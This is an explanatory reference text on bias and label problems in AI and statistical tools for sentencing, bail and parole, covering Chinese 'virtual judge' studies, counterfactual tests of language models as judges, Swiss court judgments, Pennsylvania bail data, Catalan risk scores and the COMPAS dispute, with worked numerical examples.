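A warning system of this kind uses past practice as the standard. If most judges gave migrants from other provinces longer sentences than local people, the software would flag judges who didn't. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* describes a detector with this weakness. Its developers trained a model on 460,486 published judgments and used it to look for sentences that depart from the consensus in earlier ones.

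### A virtual judge for each region

*Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether regions of China sentence alike. The best test would be to give judges from each region the same case files, but the study used models in place of the judges. It trained a separate model, or "virtual judge", on judgments from each of seven provincial-level regions, then used all seven to predict the prison term in the same set of new cases. The label was the sentence, a decision label, so each model should have learned the sentencing habits of its own region.

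For each case, the researchers calculated how far the predictions spread around their average:

S = √[(1/K) × Σ(Fᵢ − F̄)²]

K is the number of models, Fᵢ is the prediction of model i, and F̄ is the average prediction. The predictions are on a standardised scale, which means the researchers subtracted the average real sentence and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much real sentences vary. The Legal Inconsistency Coefficient is the average of S over all test cases, and it is zero if the models always agree.

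Suppose three virtual judges predict 6, 9 and 12 months for the theft of a phone. The predictions average 9 months and differ from that average by −3, 0 and 3 months. The squares of those differences average 6, and the square root of that is about 2.45 months. If real theft sentences have a standard deviation of 10 months, S is about 0.245. If the three virtual judges agree exactly on a second case, the coefficient for the two cases is about 0.12.

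To validate the measure, Wang and colleagues created inconsistency of a known size. They copied one set of cases several times and scaled the sentences in each copy differently. In one setting with two groups, for example, they made sentences about 30% shorter in one copy and 30% longer in the other. The coefficient rose with the size of the change (correlations above 0.94).

However, even when the copies were identical, the coefficient was 0.325 for theft with seven groups and 0.200 with two. Models trained on the same data differ a little by chance, and the spread among seven models is usually wider than the spread between two.

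### Region against gender

Wang and colleagues ran the same test with one model trained on men's cases and another on women's. As a control for the regional test, they randomly split one region's cases into seven groups.

| Crime | Seven regions | One region, split at random | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble (a public-order offence) | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |
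| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |

The control supports the finding that regions differ. For traffic offences, the predictions of models from seven regions differed more than four times as much as those of models from seven random parts of one region. The regional scores also barely changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018.

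The researchers conclude that gender inconsistency is much smaller than regional inconsistency. This may be true, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because the regional score comes from seven models and the gender score from two. With identical copies of the theft cases, the seven-group score was 1.6 times the two-group score, and with the real theft cases it was 1.7 times. For traffic offences the ratio was 2.2, which is harder to explain by the number of groups, although each regional model also had fewer cases to learn from than each gender model.

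The gender score for theft is 0.220, barely above the 0.200 that two identical groups produced, so it is little evidence that courts treat male and female thieves differently. It also can't show which gender would get the longer sentence, because squaring the differences in the formula removes their direction.

The same caution applies to the finding that courts are less consistent about minor crimes. Sentences for these crimes vary less, so the standard deviation is smaller and the same two-month disagreement produces a higher score. For some minor crimes, the models also had only 500 cases from each region.

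### Training a model to hide the region

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the virtual judges agree. One of their methods was adversarial training, which sets two parts of a system against each other:

1. An encoder converts the facts of a case into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses those numbers to estimate the sentence.
2. A third part, the discriminator, tries to guess from the same numbers which region the case came from.
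3. The discriminator practises guessing the region, while the encoder learns to produce numbers that make it fail.
4. The researchers then fix the encoder and train a separate predictor for each region on top of it.

They compared this with a simpler method that also shares an encoder across regions but doesn't force it to hide the region. The table gives the theft results for two of their four models: DGN, a network designed to predict prison terms, and BERT, an early general language model. The error is the average difference between the predicted and the real sentence.

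| Training method | DGN coefficient | DGN error | BERT coefficient | BERT error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate models | 0.376 | 6.7 months | 0.305 | 5.5 months |
| Shared encoder | 0.056 | 5.2 months | 0.194 | 5.0 months |
| Shared encoder with adversarial training | 0.128 | 7.4 months | 0.175 | 7.8 months |

Adversarial training reduced disagreement, but it made all four models less accurate. Some loss was to be expected if courts in different regions sentence differently, because a model that can't tell the region will then predict real sentences less well. The encoder may also discard relevant facts. If thefts of expensive goods are more common in one region, hiding the region may mean losing some information about the value of the stolen goods.

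The simpler method did better overall. It reduced disagreement in all four models and improved accuracy in three, probably because a shared encoder learns from seven times as many cases.

A lower coefficient can't prove that either method removed bias. DGN scored 0.056, far below the 0.325 it scored when the groups were identical, so sharing an encoder must have removed chance disagreement as well. Virtual judges can agree on a sentence that is unfair to the same people everywhere, like the Malaysian magistrates who follow one tool.

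### Changing one fact at a time

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a defendant, as the Indian researchers did with names. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model as fair only if such a change never alters its output.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, applied this test to 16 language models released between January 2024 and January 2025. They started with 1,100 Chinese judicial documents and varied 65 attributes with 161 possible values in total, which gave 177,100 versions of the facts. The attributes described the defendant, the victim, the judge, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer or the procedure, such as the level of the court.

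Each version contained one standard sentence, such as "Defendant is female" instead of "Defendant is male". The researchers told the model to act as a judge who knew Chinese law and to give the sentence in months. They submitted each version separately, so the model could not compare them. They also left out cases in which the law makes the attribute relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

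The study separates three faults that people often call bias. Suppose the real sentence in two cases was 30 months:

- A model is inconsistent if changing the defendant from male to female alters its prediction. It might go from 30 to 33 months in one case and from 30 to 27 in the other, which favours neither sex on average.
- It is biased if the changes tend to go the same way, as when women get 33 months in both cases.
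- It is inaccurate if it predicts 60 months for everyone. Hu and colleagues also tested for "imbalanced inaccuracy", which means larger errors for one group than for another. A model that predicts 27 months for men and 33 for women is biased, but its errors are equally large for both.

### What the models did

Fifteen of the models ran at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes their answers least random. Changing an attribute altered the sentence in 7.5% to 59% of documents, depending on the model, with a median of 17%. Most models changed their answers far more often at a higher temperature.

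The researchers measured bias by estimating how much each change moved the logarithm of the sentence, comparing each document only with other versions of itself. A coefficient of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer, so 60 months would become 63. Most of the statistically significant shifts were between 1% and 10%. The table shows some of the clearest as percentages. For each shift in the table, chance alone would produce one as large less than once in 1,000 tests.

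| Change to the case | Model | Change in sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is female, not male | Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% |
| Defendant is female, not male | Phi 4 | −3% |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | GLM-4 Flash | −11% |
| Court had restricted the suspect's freedom before trial | Phi 4 | +9% |
| High court, not a primary court | Llama 3.1 8B | +10% |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | LFM 7B | −40% |

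The fourth row shows how an earlier official decision can affect a later one. The model gave a longer sentence for the same criminal facts if a court had already restricted the suspect's freedom.

With so many tests, some shifts will look significant by chance. Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each model and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, so a model with no bias would still show about ten significant results. One of the 15 models, LFM 40B, had 12. The other 14 had between 19 and 39, too many to attribute to chance. This is good evidence that the models have biases, but any single shift that only just passed the threshold could be due to chance.

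The direction of the gender bias is less certain. Hu and colleagues write that when gender affects the sentence, models generally treat women more leniently. But in their detailed results, at least six models gave women sentences 4% to 11% longer than men. The same six gave members of ethnic minorities sentences 6% to 13% shorter than Han Chinese defendants. If someone had accidentally swapped the comparison groups for those six models, correcting the error would reverse both results and make them fit the study's summary better. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but the data are worth checking before relying on the direction.

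The models' errors were much larger than these shifts. On average, they missed the real sentence by about 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. An underestimate can't exceed 100%, so the models must have greatly overestimated many sentences. Fourteen of the 15 models also had significantly larger errors for some groups than for others.

More accurate models tended to show bias on more attributes. Hu and colleagues suggest that learning real sentencing patterns improves predictions but also makes models more biased. Part of the link may be statistical, because random answers increase a model's errors and also make its biases harder to detect. LFM 40B had the fewest significant biases, but it was also the least consistent and least accurate model, so its low count doesn't show that it is fair.

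### Where a language model's bias comes from

Rambachan and Roth's result on inherited bias concerns models trained to predict people's decisions. A general language model is trained on a vast range of text, and court judgments may be only a small part of it. Developers usually also train the model to give answers that people prefer. Bias in the criminal sentences it proposes may therefore have little to do with bias among judges.

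Hu and colleagues argue that the models tend to mirror biases found in real courts. One example is household registration, the Chinese record of where a person officially lives. Earlier research found that courts punished people registered in the countryside more severely, and the study reports that models tended to do the same. But the study compared local with non-local registration, not rural with urban, and its significant results differ in direction. Among them, GLM-4 and Phi 4 gave non-local defendants sentences about 1% longer, while Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 gave them sentences about 2% shorter.

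Other results suggest that some bias comes from outside the courts. Phi 4 gave gay and bisexual defendants sentences about 4% longer, even though Chinese judgments don't normally record a defendant's sexual orientation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that biases of this kind need not come from judicial records.

Language models also show gender bias outside court cases. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) asked four models who was at fault in everyday disputes that people had described online. Making the other party a woman raised the odds that a model blamed the writer, by a factor of 2.7 in one model and 9.2 in another. A model with this tendency could show it in a criminal case even if it had never been trained on court judgments.

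The size of the errors is another reason for doubt. Models in Hu and colleagues' study missed by more than five years, so they were not closely reproducing past sentences. Wang and colleagues' separate models, trained directly on judgments, missed by 5 to 10 months on theft and assault, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because Hu and colleagues' cases covered more kinds of crime.

Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of a language model, one with court judgments and one without, and repeating the test on both. If a bias appeared only in the copy trained with judgments, they would be the likely source. Researchers could also lengthen one group's prison sentences in the training data and see whether the model's predictions for that group changed, much as Rambachan and Roth varied the bias in New York's search records.

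### Swiss judgments and the word "victim"

The link between records and model is easier to study when researchers train the model on the records. Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, did this with 85,274 Swiss cases in German, French and Italian. The court had dismissed about three-quarters of them.

They started from an English list of descriptions of people that experts considered undesirable, translated it and added related words. They then checked whether each word appeared in dismissed cases more often than expected by chance. The French word *victime* (victim) appeared 3,928 times, including 3,132 times in dismissed cases, compared with the 2,993 expected from the overall dismissal rate.

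Wehnert and colleagues then fine-tuned a legal language model to predict the court's decisions and examined which words influenced it. *Victime* and its German equivalent, *Opfer*, consistently pushed the model towards dismissal, even in some cases the court had approved. The model had learned this association from the records, but they consider it a language artefact rather than a social bias, since "victim" is an ordinary legal term.

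Their results for other words support this reading. The German word for housewife, *Hausfrau*, was associated with approval, but its Italian equivalent, *casalinga*, was associated with dismissal. "Arab" was associated with dismissal in French and with approval in German. A prejudice shared across the court should not reverse with the language of the judgment. The words may instead indicate types of case that succeed more or less often.

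The evidence for some of these associations is also weaker than it looks. The researchers divided long cases into sections and counted words in each section, so one case could contribute several times. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they did not test whether more words were significant than would be expected by chance.

The study can't rule out bias in the Swiss court either. Judges can treat a group unfairly without using any word on the list, and the researchers did not test whether changing a person's identity changed the prediction. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of identity but could not trace it from the records into a model, as this study did with the pattern it found.

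### Newer models and the limits of swapping

The newest model tested in *LLMs on Trial* came out in January 2025, so the paper's scores don't describe the models available in late 2026. Hu and colleagues found no significant improvement with release date, but the models they compared were mostly small or medium-sized and all came out within a single year.

Most newer models reason at length before answering. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tested how this reasoning affects bias on several tasks, including one that changed only the defendant's race in descriptions taken from COMPAS records. It found that reasoning resolved some biases but created more.

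*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, in English and Mandarin. The researchers compared calls that described the suspect as a Black man with calls that didn't mention race. Three of five scenarios showed no overall effect, and the other two showed effects in opposite directions, so an average over all five would hide much of the variation. When a caller reported a man following them home at night, seven of the eleven models treated the English call as less urgent if the caller said he was Black.

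A model that passes such a test may still be unfair. Changing "migrant" to "local" in a case file leaves the criminal record unchanged, so the test misses any bias that heavier policing has added to that record. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), which makes similar swaps in models of court cases, calls the method a proxy for counterfactual fairness. Testing for counterfactual fairness in the strict sense requires a full causal account of the case, including how a person's group affected the other facts in the file.

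Developers can also train a model to pass these tests. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes training objectives that keep a model's behaviour similar when only the demographic details in a prompt change, which standard methods don't ensure. But a model that gave every defendant the same sentence would pass too, like the model that answered "no" to almost everything in the Indian-law test. *PROSE* (2026) uses pairs of cases that describe the same events but differ in one element of the offence, so that the defendant is guilty in one and innocent in the other.

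## Pennsylvania bail records: scoring people whom judges detained

The Indian, Chinese and Malaysian models that learned from court records were trained on judges' decisions. A bail tool usually learns from what defendants did, so the judge's decision is not the label, but it still affects the data. Defendants jailed until trial almost always appear in court because guards bring them there, and their records show an appearance, just as they would for released defendants who came on their own.

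Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much a model depends on how its developer treats the cases of defendants whom judges detained. They used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020 and trained models to predict who would miss court. About 3.8% of defendants had missed court.

### Which outcomes are unknown

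Chen, Li and Mao (2023) state the selective labels problem exactly in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. Let X be the recorded facts about a defendant, t(X) the model's prediction, Y what the defendant would do if released, and D a variable that is 1 if the judge released them. A developer wants to minimise P(t(X) ≠ Y), the error rate among all defendants, but can calculate only P(t(X) ≠ Y | D = 1), the error rate among those released.

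The two error rates would match if judges released people at random. If judges relied only on recorded facts, a developer could correct for the difference by giving more weight to released defendants of the kinds judges seldom release. But judges also use private information, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) reports that ignoring it makes both the predictions and the tests of them misleading. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without private information. For example, if judges never release people facing a certain charge, the data include no released defendants with that charge who could be given more weight.

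In Pennsylvania, Steging and Zbiegień sorted cases by bail status. They treated the outcome as known if the defendant had posted bail or met other conditions of release, or had lost bail for missing court. They treated it as unknown if:

- the judge had denied bail
- the defendant had paid none of the bail, or only part of it
- the court had revoked bail for another reason
- the file said "bond terminated".

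When the judge had denied bail, only 0.01% of cases ended in a missed hearing, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. When the defendant hadn't paid bail in full, the figure was 0.7%. In the "bond terminated" category, which covers dismissals, transfers and finished cases, 6.2% of defendants missed court, more than in the dataset as a whole. Many defendants in this category were probably free, in which case the study treats some real outcomes as unknown.

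The outcomes recorded for released defendants are also uncertain. Williams and Kolter (2021) extracted the data for *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* from public court files and found that the files did not note missed hearings consistently. By their count, 6.1% of released defendants in Philadelphia missed court, while an earlier study of the city put the figure at 25.8%. Part of the difference may come from the court they chose, which hears more serious cases and had an average rate of missed court appearances of 4.3% from 2016 to 2018.

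### Five ways to fill the gap

In an invented example, 100 defendants have files that look the same. A judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court, and jails the other 40. The table shows what a model would learn about such defendants under each of the five methods in the study.

| Method | Treatment of the 40 jailed defendants | Predicted chance of missing court |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Keep the recorded label, "appeared" | 6% |
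| Detention as failure | Change the label to "failed to appear" | 46% |
| Observed only | Leave them out | 10% |
| Observed and reweighted | Leave them out, and count each released defendant 1.67 times | 10% |
| Nearest neighbour | Assign labels based on similar released defendants | 6% to 10% |

"Correct labels" is an odd name for the method that leaves the records unchanged, because it assumes that everyone in jail would have come to court if released. If that were true, every past detention would have been unnecessary. Steging and Zbiegień infer instead that the method treats a forced appearance as voluntary, so detention seems to justify itself.

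Detention as failure, which the researchers devised for this study, treats everyone whom past judges jailed as someone who would have missed court. A court that used the resulting scores would detain more people like them, and those detentions would count as further failures in the next model.

The method fits cash bail especially badly. A magistrate who sets cash bail has offered release, and the defendant may stay in jail only because they can't raise the money. About a third of people awaiting trial in American jails are there for this reason. The method labels them as if the magistrate had predicted that they would miss a hearing, so a model trained on those labels may partly learn to predict who is poor.

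The observed-only method assumes that the missing cases are a random sample, as if judges had paid no attention to risk. Reweighting drops that assumption and uses a separate logistic regression to estimate the chance that each defendant's outcome was known. The defendant's weight is 1 divided by that chance, so the 60% chance in the example gives a weight of 1.67. Reweighting works only if the recorded facts capture everything that influenced the decision and every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Judges usually see a bail report with far more information than this dataset holds.

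The nearest-neighbour method finds the 52 known cases most similar to each unknown one. It also assumes that the judge knew nothing important beyond the file, and it needs a sound measure of similarity, which means deciding, for instance, whether a ten-year difference in age matters more than a prior felony. The paper doesn't specify how the 52 outcomes become one label. If the label is the majority outcome, nearly everyone in jail will be labelled as appearing, since most released defendants appear.

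De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a compromise. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method fills in a bad outcome only for cases that decision-makers consistently reject. Agreement among many judges is better evidence than one judge's decision, but judges can also agree because they share a prejudice.

### What the choice of method changed

Steging and Zbiegień combined the five methods with three types of model: logistic regression; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. The models' inputs included race and sex, but not the magistrate or anything about the bail decision. To help the models learn to predict a rare event, they used training sets in which half of the defendants had missed court. This inflates the predicted probabilities, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a defendant had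 an even chance of missing court.

They then compared the distributions of predictions using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of predictions would have to move to match another. Changing the method shifted the predictions more than changing the type of model did, but reweighting gave nearly the same predictions as leaving out the unknown cases.

Reweighting probably changed little because defendants with the same file all get the same weight. In the invented example, their failure rate therefore stays at 10%. Reweighting changes only how much each kind of file counts, which matters mainly when a model is too simple to fit every kind well. The results could be just as similar if judges had jailed exactly the people who would have missed court, so they don't show that dropping the jailed defendants was harmless.

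Two methods can also produce the same spread of scores while rating different people as risky. The study gives less evidence on this, but the inputs XGBoost relied on most did vary with the method. Nine inputs were among its fifteen most important under every method, while twelve others ranked that high under three methods or fewer. The main charge and the type of lawyer were always in the top three. Public defenders mostly represent people who can't afford a lawyer, so wealth may affect the score whichever method the developer picks.

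Accuracy can't show which method is right. The researchers used a measure that is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction, and on the known cases every combination scored between 9.8 and 11.5. These scores are low and close together, and they leave out the people in jail. On the unknown cases all the scores were below 3, but the "right answer" for those cases was usually a court appearance that detention had forced. According to the paper's text, correct labels did worst on the known cases, but its figures show that detention as failure did worse with all three models and that correct labels did best with the random forest.

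Steging and Zbiegień leave measuring fairness between groups to future work. Williams and Kolter estimated that nearly all of the 50 busiest magistrates in their data were more willing to set cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants who were equally likely to miss court. They assumed that magistrates use cash bail only to get people to court, so a magistrate who was worried about public safety could look biased. If the estimate is right, counting detention as failure should raise Black defendants' scores and using correct labels should lower them, as happened to group B in the earlier bail example. The dataset records race, so anyone could check by comparing the groups' average scores under each method.

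### Testing a model on the most lenient judges' cases

Another way to deal with missing outcomes is to start with the most lenient judges, who leave fewer outcomes missing because they detain fewer people. The test of New York's predicted judge did this, then added detentions to the ones those judges had ordered. Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors call this method contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

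In the invented example from the start of this reference, the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A model then jails the 20 of those 90 it rates riskiest. If 11 of those 20 are among the 18 who missed court, 7 of the 70 people still free missed court. The strict judge also releases 70 people, but 10 of them miss court, so the model does better.

The test can't evaluate a plan to release 95 of every 100 people, because no judge released that many. It also counts the lenient judge's 10 detentions as the model's, though the model might not have chosen them, so it compares the strict judge with the lenient judge and the model combined.

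Contraction evaluates a model that already exists. Chen and colleagues use differences between judges to train one. Under certain assumptions, the chance that a person with file X would miss court is

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

where Y is 1 if the person would miss court, Z identifies the judge and Cov is covariance, a measure of how two things vary together. With two judges who see equal numbers of similar defendants, this becomes the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases. For the invented judges it is the 40% calculated earlier.

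That must be wrong as an estimate for all defendants, because the true figure lies between 18% and 28%. The formula fails because it assumes that, among people with the same file, how much the judges disagree about someone is unrelated to that person's real risk. In practice, lenient and strict judges mostly agree about the safest defendants and disagree about riskier ones. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumptions overly strong. They offer a second version that allows for a range of possible risks and searches for the model with the smallest worst-case error.

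*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has the same limit. It studies the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy that an algorithm could achieve, but it can give only ranges for these trade-offs when judges know things that are not in the records.

It might be possible to compare judges in Philadelphia, where six magistrates take turns presiding over four-hour shifts of bail hearings. Steging and Zbiegień removed the magistrate's identity because it should not affect whether a defendant comes to court. That is sensible for a score, but knowing the magistrate could have helped to narrow down how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

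### A fairness correction that misses the people in jail

A model adjusted to be fair on incomplete data can still be unfair to people outside those data. Kallus and Zhou, who call this residual unfairness, found it in a study of New York police stops and name bail as another setting where it can occur.

Suppose two groups each include 100 defendants who would come to court if released. A model scores their risk from 1 to 10, and ten of these defendants in each group receive each score. The judge released all 100 in group A. In group B, the judge released all those with scores of 1 to 5 but only half of those with higher scores, so the records cover 75 of the 100.

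The developer wants the tool to wrongly detain 20% of reliable people in each group. In group A, that means detaining those with scores of 9 and 10. In group B, the records contain only five people at each of the higher scores, so the tool must also detain those with a score of 8 to reach 20%, or 15 of 75. Because this correction carries forward the old judge's harshness, the tool wrongly detains 20 reliable people in group A and 30 in group B once the court applies it to everybody.

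Kallus and Zhou prove that the remaining gap equals the difference between the two groups' changes in error rate from the records to the full population. Here the rate rises by 10 points in group B and doesn't change in group A, so the gap is 10 points. A correction eliminates the gap only if past selection distorted both groups' error rates equally.

Their remedy is to reweight the records, which requires information about the people missing from them. Courts have this information because they keep files on defendants they jailed, whereas police have no files on pedestrians they never stopped. In the example, counting each released member of group B with a score above 5 twice restores the full 100 people, and the developer would then detain only those with scores of 9 and 10. This works because the judge in the example relied only on the score. The same kind of weighting hardly changed the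 Pennsylvania predictions, but it can still change a measure of fairness, because error rates depend on how many people have each score.

### What a defendant can contest

If a court file wrongly lists a missed hearing, a defendant's lawyer can show that the notice went to the wrong address. A lawyer can't dispute an imputed label this way because, as Steging and Zbiegień point out, it does not record a verifiable event, and nobody can demonstrate what would have happened if a judge had granted bail. Developers may also keep details of the method secret, such as how they measured similarity.

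The defendant's position is even weaker because the imputed labels belong to other people. Ray, the invented shoplifter, can correct the facts in his own file, but his score also depends on the labels a developer assigned to thousands of strangers in jail. Even if one of those strangers could prove that they would have come to court, Ray's score would hardly change.

Ray could more usefully ask how far his score depends on how the developer labels jailed defendants. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that correct labels and labels that count detention as failure could serve as lower and upper bounds when testing a model. A court could apply the same idea to one person. If Ray is above the cut-off for detention with both sets of labels, arguing about labels won't help him much. If he is above it only when the developer counts every jailed defendant as a failure, his lawyer can tell the judge that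 the recommendation rests on an assumption nobody can check. The lawyer would need access to both versions of the model, and courts would have to require the developer to provide it.

Correcting a risk score may not be enough if the old score stays on file. In Catalonia, prosecutors have reportedly opposed parole by citing high scores from RisCanvi, the prison service's risk tool, after prison staff had already lowered those scores and explained why (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*).

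### Taking the lower risk when models disagree

Many models can be about equally accurate, and they may disagree about the same person. A prisoner's score then depends partly on which model the developer happened to choose. In a study announced in November 2026, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of these models produces.

The researchers used data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. The label was whether the person entered prison to serve a new sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Everyone in the data had left prison, so no outcome was missing because a judge had refused release. The researchers found 78 simple scoring models whose error on the training data was within one percentage point of the lowest they had found, and whose error rates differed little by age, sex and nationality.

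Equally accurate models can still disagree often. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 30% of people. If they are all wrong about the same people, they always agree. If the errors are spread evenly, three models misjudge each person and seven don't, so for each person, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree. Singh and Castillo prove that an even spread produces the most disagreement. Their own 78 models agreed far more often than that. Two picked at random agreed on about 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same answer for nearly 70%. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

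The table applies the study's error rates for 2019 releases to 1,000 people, of whom 290 return to prison and 710 don't.

| Tool | Wrongly rated as likely to return | Returned despite a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 37 | 244 |
| One new scoring model | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 197 | 90 |

Compared with a single new model, the lowest-risk policy wrongly rates 108 fewer people as likely to return, but misses 41 more who do return. It also nearly eliminates differences between groups in how often people are wrongly rated as likely to return. However, RisCanvi, the tool now used to rate prisoners, misses most of those who return and wrongly flags very few others. Replacing it with the lowest-risk policy would therefore wrongly flag more people.

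Part of the policy's success may come from correcting a fault in the training data. A return to prison is known as soon as it happens, but a person counts as not having returned only after five years. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the researchers could train only on people who had gone back. This made reoffending look more common than it was, and any rule that lowers scores would help offset that. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this and note that any tool built on recent releases has the same problem. They found the policy more accurate than averaging the models, choosing one at random or taking the highest score. Comparing the policy with raising one model's cut-off would show how much the disagreement between models contributes.

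They argue that Spanish law allows for doubt, because it requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour before release, and that criminal law traditionally resolves doubt in favour of the accused. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy. Prisoners can't see the scoring rule, let alone find an equally good model that would have rated them lower. The policy would work as a "built-in appeal", giving them what a successful objection would have won. The researchers accept that it would also miss more cases, to the public's detriment.

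The idea does not apply well to Pennsylvania's five methods. Officials could establish the outcomes used to test all the Catalan models, but nobody knows how accurate the five methods are for people in jail. For the kinds of defendant whom judges usually detained, the lowest score would tend to come from correct labels. Choosing that score would mean assuming, for the defendant's benefit, that everyone in jail would have come to court. A court might want to make that choice openly, since the law presumes these defendants innocent.

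The policy also cannot correct label bias, because if every model learns from the same inflated arrest figures, even the lowest score will be too high.

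## COMPAS in Broward County: arrests as the measure of reoffending

The Pennsylvania records can't show how people in jail would have behaved if released. In the best-known dispute over a court tool, the difficulty lies in using records of new arrests to measure reoffending. Most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a COMPAS questionnaire, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

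*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compares two people accused of petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 and had four juvenile misdemeanors on her record. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He got a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse burglary.

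Age probably explains part of that contrast. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", even after adjusting for race, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. The case against COMPAS therefore depends on the overall statistics rather than on the comparison between these two people.

### Counting the errors

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. It matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors for about 4% of the 400 people it checked. Its main comparison used 7,214 people and a two-year follow-up period. A new arrest for a criminal offence counted as reoffending, but a traffic ticket or an arrest for missing court did not. ProPublica treated a medium or high score (5 to 10) as a prediction that the person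 would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

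ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than black ones to have had a low score.

Northpointe, the developer, responded by citing the last row, which shows that among people with medium or high scores, about the same share of each group had a new arrest. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found a similar result for individual scores. For example, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. A judge can therefore read a 7 the same way for Black and white defendants, a property statisticians call calibration.

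Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, doesn't remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Differences in criminal record don't fully explain the gap either. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that to 1.7.

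A later paper, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), showed that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow someone scored in September 2014 for only 19 months. It kept that person in the data only if they had a new arrest. The data therefore make reoffending look more common than it was, as the Catalan prison data did.

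The mistake affects the company's figures more than ProPublica's main ones. ProPublica's 45% and 23% are calculated only from people with no new arrest, all of whom it had followed for the full two years. The company's 63% and 59% include the surplus of people with new arrests, so both are probably too high.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic:

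FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who have a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who have a new arrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk.

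The tool correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1−p, the share with no new arrest, gives the formula for the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool flags people as likely to be arrested again, and is used on two groups of 1,200 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags have a new arrest (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 35% of those who have a new arrest (an FNR of 0.35). In group A, half the people have a new arrest. The tool flags 390 of those 600 and wrongly flags 260 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 43%. In group B, 40% have a new arrest. The tool flags 312 of those 480 and wrongly flags 208 of the other 720, a false positive rate of 29%. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by the company's measure, but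 a person with no new arrest is much more likely to be flagged in group A than in group B.

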